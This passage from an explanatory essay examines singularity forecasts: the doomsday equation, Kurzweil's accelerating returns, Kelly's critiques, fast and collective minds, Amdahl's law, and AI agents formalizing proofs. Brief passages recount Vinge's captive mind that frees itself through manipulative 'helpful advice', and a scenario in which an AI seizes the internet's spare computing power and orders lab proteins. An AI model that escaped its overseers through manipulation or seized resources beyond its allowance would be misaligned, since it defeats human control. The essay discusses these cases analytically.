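| 2022 | 37 billion | 8 billion |
| 1 July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.30 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.33 billion |

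The last figure is the United Nations projection for 1 July, extended at a growth rate of 0.83 per cent a year. Nobody has an exact count, and the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower projection, 8.2 billion for July.

The formula was fairly accurate for three decades, and at first its predictions were even too low. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993, halfway to the supposed doomsday.

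The formula failed because people had fewer children. Women had five children on average when the paper came out, according to Hart, and now they have 2.2. For the formula to hold, annual population growth had to rise from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to more than 100 per cent at the beginning of 2026. Instead it has dropped below 1 per cent. An analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) suggests that women are probably already having too few children to keep the population from eventually shrinking.

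Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. This is true of the equation but not of the article, which recommended cutting the average family to just over two children and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, whose aim was partly to show how hopeless it is to assume that a system's behaviour will stay the same. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds von Foerster's intentions harder to determine, since he never wrote about human population again.

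The formula would have failed even if nobody had wanted smaller families. Suppose that a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, that each has a baby every year and that nobody dies. The population would then grow by about 25 per cent a year, but the formula required faster growth than that from late 2022 onwards. Pregnancy is a bottleneck, a step that limits growth however fast everything else becomes. This limit did not affect how well the formula fitted past data, because no population in the previous two thousand years had come close to it.

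A hyperbola satisfies Kelly's sentence only in the last ten minutes before it reaches infinity. World population left its hyperbola more than thirty years before that point. The fit also had a margin of error of five and a half years, so nobody could have used it to identify those ten minutes.

Dates predicted from economic output have been even less stable. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the predicted date of infinite growth depends on which centuries are used. Growth between the years 0 and 500 points to a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 points to about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 points to the later twentieth century. One modeller, commenting in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, said the data were so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to an informal argument.

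The recent slowdown does not rule out another acceleration in growth. An essay published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. But a new burst would need its own cause, and its date cannot be predicted from the earlier growth curve.

### Inventions made from other inventions

The number of inventions could more plausibly grow hyperbolically than the human population, whose growth is limited by the nine months a pregnancy takes. Many inventions combine earlier ones, and the number of possible combinations rises faster than the number of inventions. Ten inventions make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. The economist Brian Arthur suggested that this explains why technology has accelerated. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé,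 Amor and Valverde, 2016) works out when combining inventions would lead to a singularity.

In their simplest model, any two inventions are equally likely to combine, and none ever becomes obsolete. The rate of invention is then proportional to N², where N is the number of inventions so far. Doubling N quadruples the rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doubling times form the halving series again, so N reaches infinity at a finite date.

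Real inventions become obsolete, so Solé and colleagues added ageing to their model. They measured an invention's age by how many others had appeared since, and tried two ways for its usefulness to decline with age.

If usefulness declines as a power of age, even very old inventions keep a small chance of contributing to new ones. The rate of invention is then proportional to N^(k(1−γ)), where k is the number of inventions that go into a new one and γ measures how fast they age. For γ below 1, the number of inventions reaches infinity in a finite time if k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). Combining two inventions at a time is enough for this if inventions don't age, but with γ = 0.5 it gives only exponential growth, and a singularity requires combining more than two on average.

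If usefulness declines exponentially with age, there is no singularity for any value of k. Inventors can effectively use only a fixed number of the most recent inventions, so the number of useful combinations stops rising. New inventions then arrive at a constant rate, and each doubling of the total takes longer than the one before. Older inventions fall into what the paper calls a "black hole" of obsolete technology, which grows as fast as technology itself. Kelly's sentence can then never come true, because every five minutes brings the same amount of change.

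But in its early phase, the exponential version looks like hyperbolic growth, with an apparent date for the singularity. Someone in that phase could not tell from the curve alone whether it would go on accelerating. Solé and colleagues show that the total number of US patents rose at an increasing rate between 1835 and 2010, but they did not set out to fit the model to those data. They also left out any limit on the resources available for developing new technologies. Their results therefore do not show which kind of ageing real technology has. Finding out would require measuring how often new inventions still draw on very old ones.

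## Kurzweil's accelerating returns and Kelly's objection

Kurzweil expected progress to keep speeding up because he thought each invention made the next one easier, an idea similar to the one behind Solé's model. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Kelly's five-minutes sentence summarised where Kurzweil thought the law would lead, but within months Kelly was arguing that it would not lead to a singularity.

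### How the law is supposed to work

Kurzweil sets out the law in the second chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. It starts from positive feedback, in which an evolutionary process uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were designing new ones on existing computers, which worked out many of the details. Because Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, he applies the same reasoning to DNA, which gave evolution a way to record its results and build on them.

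Kurzweil calls a method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, a "paradigm". Each paradigm's progress follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then explosively, then levels off as the method nears its limits. By then a successor is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and by about 1960 transistors were well established in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and their S-curves together form one long exponential.

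The feedback also works through money. As computers became more useful, people spent more on improving them, and the industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to over a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005. Kurzweil concludes that the doubling time should shrink. By his figures, the computing power that a given sum could buy took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and about one year by 2005. Kelly's sentence depends most on this step, because it can become true only if doubling times shrink.

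Kurzweil uses two doubling times that are easy to confuse. The performance of information technology doubles about once a year. The overall rate of technological progress, which he calls the "paradigm-shift rate", doubles every ten years.

Nothing in the theory guarantees that a new S-curve will begin whenever an old one ends. Kurzweil relies on precedent and on a long survey of candidates for the next paradigm. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended the law from a reflection on computer hardware to a statement about the purpose of the universe, with the Singularity as humanity's "destiny". A law that broad is hard to test, but Kurzweil gives numbers for the part about technology.

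### A century of progress in twenty-five years

In the book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil recalls a debate in which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But he believed the rate was doubling every decade, so he expected a century's worth of progress in twenty-five years.

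The sum does not quite work if the rate rises smoothly. If progress is measured in years at the starting rate, then after t years the rate has risen to 2^(t/10), and total progress is about 14.4 × (2^(t/10) − 1). Twenty-five years therefore produce about 67 years of progress, and a century of progress takes almost thirty years.

Kurzweil's answer is exactly right if every year is counted at the rate reached only at the end of its decade. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times and five at eight times make 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. Kurzweil probably used this shortcut, since it also reproduces two other figures in the chapter.

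| Period | Kurzweil's figure, in years of progress at the rate of about 2000 | Smoothly rising rate | Each decade at its closing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | about 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Next 25 years | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Twenty-first century | about 20,000 | 14,800 | 20,460 |

A delay of five years would not trouble Kurzweil much. The thin evidence for his ten-year doubling is a more serious problem. He says that the time people take to adopt a new technology halves every decade, and gives the telephone and the mobile phone as examples. Two examples are too few to establish a trend, but even the two he chose don't fit his claim. The telephone, invented in the late nineteenth century, took about fifty years to come into wide use, and the mobile phone took ten years about a century later. Halving every decade over that century would have cut fifty years to eighteen days. A fall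 from fifty years to ten in a century is a halving every forty-odd years.

Even if the law held exactly, its ten-year doubling time would be far too long to produce the change Kelly describes in five minutes. The closest claim in the chapter is Kurzweil's remark that scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. That is about eight years of progress in five minutes.

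### Computing and the rest of the economy

The law fits computers much better. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. That matches the sixteen-month doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book.

But in the 2005 book Kurzweil had put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to keep falling. Yearly doubling alone would have produced a gain of about 260,000-fold. In remarks reproduced on LifeArchitect's page *Ray Kurzweil*, he puts the gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, or one doubling every eighteen months on average. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday he called the record "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time. His later numbers are therefore good evidence for exponential growth in computing, but they show little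 of the extra acceleration he once expected.

Cheap computing may not speed up everything else. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, noted that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day. Computers and communications had changed enormously, but he thought progress elsewhere had "slowed to a crawl".

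Quiggin argued that the outcome depends on how people respond to falling prices. If the price of computing halves and people buy more than twice as much, they spend more on it in total, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. Eventually most of the economy grows about as fast as computer chips improve. If people buy less than twice as much, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Quiggin judged that demand was slightly above this threshold in 2005. He did not believe that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out a period of extraordinary growth.

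### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two best-known dates come from the curve for computing. He estimated that a computer would need up to 10^16 calculations per second to do what a human brain does, and expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. He expected the software to come largely from studying the brain, region by region. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges chat by text with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart.

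The Singularity would follow in 2045, as people merged with their machines. Kurzweil argued that the biological part of human intelligence stays the same size while the artificial part at least doubles every year, so the artificial part would soon predominate once people had computers in their brains. He expected tiny robots in the brain's capillaries to connect the two parts. He also expected growth rates to stay finite, however extreme the result.

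The 2024 book keeps both dates, but some of the details have changed.

| | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| A computer passes the Turing test | by the end of the 2020s | 2029 |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| Computing power per dollar doubles | about every year | about every 16 months |
| Nanotechnology | brain-scanning robots by the 2020s | maturing in the 2030s |
| Merger | robots in the brain's capillaries | upper layers of the brain linked to the cloud |

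Kurzweil's predicted date for nanotechnology has therefore slipped by roughly a decade, while his date for the merger that depends on it has not changed. He told Science Friday that he was "sticking with" 2045 and that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2029. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news item from September, he still expects a millionfold gain in human intelligence by 2045.

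The 2029 forecast has become harder to meet. In an interview summarised in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, Kurzweil says that a machine that passes the Turing test only matches an ordinary person. He now expects that by 2029 a machine will have expert knowledge of thousands of fields and be able to combine ideas from all of them. Anyone who scores the forecast will have to decide which version to use.

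### Kelly's essay

Kelly raised four objections in his 2006 essay on The Technium. Two are about what machines could do. He argued that superintelligence might not make anyone immortal, and that human minds may not be able to build minds that can build better ones. The other two are about Kurzweil's curve and what people would notice as they lived through it.

An exponential drawn on ordinary graph paper seems to shoot upwards near the right-hand edge. If the graph covers ten more years, the part that looked vertical looks almost flat, and a new vertical part appears at the new edge. Philip Winston drew a series of graphs to show this, and Kelly added them to the essay. Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage" because the position of the steep part depends on where the graph ends, so people on an exponential will always think they have just reached it.

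Kelly's main exhibit was a chart by Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with most of what Kurzweil wrote. Drum had extended "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's book that plots milestones in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten, and the points lie close to a straight line. At both ends of the line, the wait is roughly half the time between the milestone and the present. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and the next kind of cell took two billion years to appear. The personal computer appeared almost thirty years before the book, and the World Wide Web followed fourteen years later.

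The line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have arrived about once a week. Ten minutes before the present, they would be five minutes apart. Kelly took the chart to mean that the singularity was "now", and added that Benjamin Franklin would have reached the same conclusion in 1800.

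Kelly mistakenly treated this line as one more exponential. If each wait is half the time that remains, the waits form a halving series and growth is hyperbolic. A hyperbola, unlike an exponential, has a special date, but here that date is the present only because Kurzweil measured every milestone's age from the present. If Franklin had measured from 1800, the points for early life and the first stone tools would hardly have moved, because two centuries is tiny compared with millions of years. Those old milestones fit a singularity in 1800, 2005 or 2045 equally well. Kelly was right that nobody can read a date off the chart, though his reason was not quite correct.

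Kelly's last objection, which he considered the most important, was that people cannot see a transition while they are inside it, because they can recognise the new level only once they have reached it. He imagined cavemen round a fire, one of whom realises that they are all talking but cannot get the others to see what he means. Kelly expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new developed unnoticed.

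### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered on 3 May 2006. He agreed that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but said that the singularity did not involve infinity. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders cannot easily see past. He also argued that smooth growth can transform the world once it reaches a certain scale. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million to 80 million on a curve of the same shape, and this growth changed how people lived.

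Kurzweil's best point is that an exponential can have an important date if it reaches a fixed level, and Kelly's argument about the shape of the curve does not address this. In a parable from Kurzweil's book, lily pads keep doubling on a lake. They cover less than 1 per cent of it when the owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. No point on their growth curve is special, but they fill the lake on a definite day because its size is fixed. For Kurzweil, the fixed level is the computing power of the human brain. Kelly called the comparison between neurons and transistors "very crude", and Kurzweil replied that he had made four separate estimates, all between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. The curve cannot show what happens once computers pass that level, because that depends on minds and software.

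Kelly's objection still holds against some of Kurzweil's other language. The 2005 book describes technology as just reaching the "knee of the curve", and the 2024 book places the start of the "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. An exponential curve has no such point, because where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

Kurzweil and his critics are more evenly matched on Drum's chart. Kurzweil had already told Drum by email in September 2005 that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, and he repeated this to Kelly. He was right that such a chart cannot show the future, since each step to the right only brings the reader ten times closer to the present. But Drum had extended the line over thirty years that were already past. If the pattern were a real regularity, it should have held for those years too, and it did not. Kurzweil answered that the chart shows only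 that change has accelerated in the past. That is a reasonable claim, but it means that the "Countdown to Singularity" does not show that a singularity is coming.

Kurzweil did not directly answer Kelly's point about seeing a transition from inside, and his own black hole metaphor rather supports it. According to general relativity, someone crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special. Kelly's examples are less convincing, because language took so many generations to develop that nobody lived through the whole change. People who lived through a transition lasting a few years could compare it with their own memories, and a transition lasting five minutes would be hard to miss. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a podcast interview in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Altman may be seeing a transition from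 inside, which would contradict Kelly's last objection, or he may, like others before him, just think that the steep part of the curve is now.

Kelly called the singularity a continuum rather than a discrete event, and Kurzweil agreed in almost the same words.

### Who chose the milestones?

The Countdown chart also depends on which events count as milestones. The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had chosen the steps that led to humans, such as the first mammals and the first primates. The ancestors of cows went through similar steps, so a chart drawn for cows would show the same acceleration for most of the history of life.

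Memory could produce the same pattern. People know far more about the last hundred years than about the nine hundred before that. If a historian lists as many events for the last hundred years as for the previous nine hundred, and as many again for the nine thousand before that, the points will fall on a straight line however fast things changed.

Kurzweil expected this criticism and addressed it in the book. He plotted fifteen lists of key events, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. He then plotted 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had extracted from thirteen lists by grouping similar events. These plots are good evidence against the suspicion that Kurzweil chose events to suit his theory, but they don't rule out a bias that all the lists share,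 because people compiled every list looking back from roughly the same date. The fifteen lists are also not fully independent, since two of them bear Modis's name.

Modis draws the opposite conclusion from his own milestones. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) assumes that all 28 were equally important, so a shorter wait for the next one means a larger jump in complexity. Modis then fits an exponential and an S-curve to the running total of complexity. Both fit about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the latest point. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, whereas the S-curve predicts the next two in about 2033 and 2078. Modis looked for events comparable to the Internet, the discovery of DNA's structure or nuclear energy, and found none since the 1990s.

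Many people would now add AI to the list, but that would make one new milestone instead of five. The missing milestones are good evidence against a runaway that should have been over by about 2022. They are weaker evidence against Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he did not derive from this chart. Modis's S-curve is also uncertain, because it places the present almost exactly at the halfway point, where an S-curve has just begun to bend away from an exponential.

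### Kurzweil's forecasting record

The accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions varies widely depending on who scores them. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contained 108 predictions for 2009. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he marked 89 of them "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct". In a broader count, 127 of 147 predictions were correct, and he cited the resulting 86 per cent in a later interview with TWiT.

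Others have graded Kurzweil's predictions less generously. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, compared several independent gradings of the 2009 predictions. Armstrong's own was the most favourable. The harshest group of volunteers judged 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim to be right more than half the time, but still thought this respectable, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions and someone guessing at random would have done much worse.

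Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers did the scoring. They found more than half of the predictions false, a considerably worse result than for the earlier set, and agreed with one another moderately well. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong adds that most people's twenty-year forecasts from 1999 would probably have been much worse.

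A single percentage can be misleading, because one correct guess about computer chips can count as a dozen correct predictions. Outside computing, Kurzweil's predictions have often been far too early. In 2003, for example, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil predicted it would take five to ten years, but no such drug had arrived by 2013.

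Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has fared much better than most experts expected. He recalls that about 80 per cent of the specialists at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed it would come, but thought it would take a century. Respondents to a 2018 survey still expected it around 2060. By May 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus also predicted 2029, and their estimate later moved as early as 2026, which Kurzweil joked put him among the slow ones.

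In a 2024 talk quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 people who look after themselves will gain back a full year of life expectancy for every year they live.

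## What a mind faster than a human one could and could not speed up

Kurzweil's claim that his imagined scientists could make a century of progress in an hour depends on their speed, not their extra intelligence. At a million times human speed, even scientists no smarter than today's could do 114 years of thinking in an hour. Whether they would also make a century of progress depends on how much of their work is thinking.

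### Weak and strong superhumanity

In his 1993 paper, Vinge called a mind that only thinks faster than a human one "weakly superhuman". A mind with "strong superhumanity" would differ in more than speed, though he found it hard to say what the difference would be like. To suggest how large it would be, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He clearly expected the answer to be no, but allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

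The dog example illustrates how speed can fail to make up for a missing ability, but it is a poor guide to what a fast human mind could do, because dogs cannot write down what they learn. People have had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years, and in that time have gone from stone tools to computers by recording their discoveries and building on them. A fast human mind that kept good notes might make a lot of progress without being any smarter.

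Vinge thought weak superhumanity would be formidable. In his example, captors who think a million times more slowly than you have shut you in your house. He argued that within a few years of your own time, you could probably think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Five years of your planning would take two minutes and 38 seconds of the captors' time. He also guessed that such a mind would "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time, but at that speed the mind would experience three weeks as more than 57,000 years.

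Extra speed can also improve the quality of a mind's decisions, but only where a longer search would find something better and the mind knows how to search. Computer scientist Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) compares tic-tac-toe with chess. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a faster perfect player only makes the same move sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy in principle, but no computer could search every line of play to the end. A faster chess computer can search further in the time allowed, so it plays better moves.

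### What extra speed amounts to

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that thinks as a human does, only much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. In the same passage, an emulation running at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

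These examples are about right. Five hours at 10,000 times human speed amount to 5.7 years, a reasonable time for a thesis, and eight hours at a million times amount to 913 years. Bostrom is less accurate about a friend's falling teacup. He says a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would watch it fall for several hours, but a cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes.

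| Speed relative to a human mind | Thinking time in five minutes | Apparent duration of a one-metre fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 2.5 hours | 14 seconds |
| 10,000 times | 35 days | 75 minutes |
| 1 million times | 9.5 years | 5 days |
| 105 billion times | 1 million years | 1,500 years |

The last row is the speed a single mind would need to fit a million years of thought into Kelly's five minutes. That is far faster than Bostrom's comparison of brains and computers supports. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, electronic components can run about ten million times as fast as neurons and communicate about two million times as fast. Signal delays would therefore start to limit a brain-sized emulation with the same wiring at around two million times human speed. At that speed, it could do about 19 years of thinking in five minutes.

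Signals cannot travel faster than light, so beyond that point the designers would have to shorten the distances. To reach 105 billion times human speed, they would have to shrink a brain 15 centimetres long to about three micrometres, less than half the width of a red blood cell. Its components would also have to be about 10,000 times faster than Bostrom's. A differently designed mind might need fewer long-distance signals, so such speeds may still be possible, but nobody has a design that would reach them.

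About 105,000 emulations, each a million times as fast as a person, would together do a million years of thinking in five minutes, but each would have thought for only about nine and a half years.

### One fast system or many copies

Bostrom calls a large group of cooperating minds a "collective superintelligence" and distinguishes it from a fast one. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do best on tasks they can divide into parts, and they lose time telling one another what they have done.

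Today's AI has gained much more from running more copies than from running faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models generate output up to 30 per cent faster than their predecessors, with an optional fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Meanwhile, the company's researchers used to run dozens of copies on one problem and now run a thousand.

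The problem was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how agents, which are AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, first did this in August 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a second run with a newer model. The table compares the two runs, with rates calculated from the totals. Tokens are the words and word fragments in which language models write.

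| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Tokens per second, whole team | 6,300 | 19,000 |
| Tokens per second, each agent | about 125, if there were 50 agents | 19 |
| Human help | occasional instructions | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |

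A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, and people speak about two and a half words a second. By this crude measure, each agent wrote between six and forty times as fast as a person talks, even counting the time it spent waiting for other programs. This is far below Bostrom's factor of 10,000.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, because the team produced output about three times as fast and wrote about a third as much. The second team had at least ten times as many agents, so output per agent fell. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of adding agents, because the second team also had a better model and started with the 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved.

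Researchers disagree about what larger teams of AI agents can do. Naam (2026) concludes from the available experiments in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents solve many problems sooner but add much less ability to solve harder ones. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) got better results by letting agents share their findings in a common folder while they worked. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could.

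These findings conflict less than they seem to. If extra independent attempts achieve little, a team can match four times as many independent agents and still fall far short of a better mind. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress, as is often the case in research on hard problems. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. A shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than these constraints have, but that might change if AI made researchers abundant.

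Multiplying the speed of minds by their number can therefore be misleading. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five AI researchers to imagine an AI company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human. It described this as a 900-fold increase in mental labour. Replacing each employee with 900 copies at human speed would give the same total, but those copies could not finish a long chain of reasoning any sooner than one person.

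### The view from outside and from inside

Hutter imagines a whole society of minds speeding up together as software in a virtual world. He calls these minds "insiders" and the ordinary humans watching from the physical world "outsiders".

Outsiders watching the virtual world see a speed explosion. At first they can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. At a million times human speed, it would take them nine and a half years to watch what happened in five minutes. Eventually their recording equipment cannot keep up, and they can measure only coarse physical and statistical properties. The insiders also have good reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter doubts that outsiders would still recognise what they saw as intelligence. They would be safe enough if the virtual world ran on a fixed amount of matter.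 If it kept converting more matter into computers, they would soon have to compete with it for resources and would lose.

If insiders' surroundings speed up at the same rate as their thoughts, they may notice nothing, because a day still feels like a day and contains the usual amount of news. They could detect the change only by observing the physical world, which would seem to slow down. If the speed-up were hyperbolic, an endless future for the insiders would fit into a finite time outside, and they would see the outside world slow to a halt. Extra computing power could instead be used to add more insiders. Their society might then produce more inventions per year of outside time, but no individual would become faster or cleverer.

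In Hutter's scenario, Kelly's five-minutes sentence could be true by the outsiders' clock while the insiders lived through a million ordinary years. The changes would be too fast for the outsiders to follow, but the insiders could follow them and would not find them fast.

But the scenario works only if everything the insiders care about is inside the computer. When they need something from the physical world, they have to wait for it at the world's usual speed. Hutter notes that such a mind can reflect longer on each observation, and so decide better, but receives less information for each hour of thought. For a mind running at a million times human speed, a one-week laboratory test would take about 19,000 years of subjective time.

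### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kelly based a second argument against the singularity on delays of this kind. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he accepted that a machine smarter than people might well emerge by 2045 or much earlier. He then supposed that people recognised one on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and answered that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly was replying to a scenario he attributed to "Singularitans". In it, a new AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours and, a few hours later, works out how to design artificial proteins. It then emails orders to a dozen laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced ones. Kelly thought the scenario confused intelligence with work. He called the belief that thinking well enough can solve any problem "thinkism".

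Kelly's main example was ageing. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything biologists have published, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, but someone has to test them against the things they simulate, which change at their own pace.

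Kelly conceded that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and he hoped it would do so significantly, so his argument is only against instant results. It works well against the five-minutes sentence, because even the scenario he ridiculed allows two days for laboratory work and mail, which is 576 times as long as five minutes. It supports his conclusion that readers "can relax" much less well, because progress that takes years instead of minutes could still upend their lives.

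### Amdahl's law

How much difference do the slow steps make? The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the usual answer in 1967, when he was considering how far one could speed up a computer by improving part of it. If a share s of the total time cannot shrink, and everything else becomes k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, the whole can go at most ten times as fast.

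*Amdahl's law and agentic coding* gives the example of a cook who spends 15 minutes chopping vegetables and 45 minutes roasting them. Buying ready-cut vegetables reduces the chopping time to one minute. The cook now prepares the vegetables 15 times as fast, but dinner takes 46 minutes instead of an hour.

| Share of time that cannot shrink | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 1,000 times as fast | Rest a million times as fast |
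|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 per cent | 9.9 times | 500 times | 999 times |

If half the time a project takes goes to steps that faster thinking cannot shorten, a mind a million times as fast as a human one is hardly more useful than one ten times as fast. Fields with almost no such steps get most of the benefit of very fast thinking.

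A million years of progress could happen in five minutes only if the steps that faster thinking cannot shorten took no more than five minutes in total. If the rest of the progress depended on even one overnight experiment, Kelly's sentence would be false.

The law is exact, but s is usually a guess. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that published estimates of how much knowledge work must stay with people come from studies of how they spend their time now. None measures the minimum the work requires, which can be very different. A chemist may run forty tests because the problem requires forty, or because running them is easier than working out which three would settle it.

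### Mathematics needs no laboratory

Mathematics should be one of the easiest subjects to speed up, since mathematicians need no experiments on living things and no collider. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem wrote in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, so they did not have to wait for a human referee. Both their ideas and the tests of those ideas ran on computers, which is about as close as real research comes to Hutter's virtual world.

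Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Translating the proof into Lean is laborious because human authors skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier work, most of which nobody had translated. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a joint effort in 2024 and expected it to take years. According to Anthropic, the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code. If the human effort had needed three years, the agents would have been about 100 times as fast.

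In October the company Axiom Math finished an even larger job, formalizing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from the finite simple ones. About 100 mathematicians had proved that the list of finite simple groups is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents also found 34 significant places where the published arguments needed repair.

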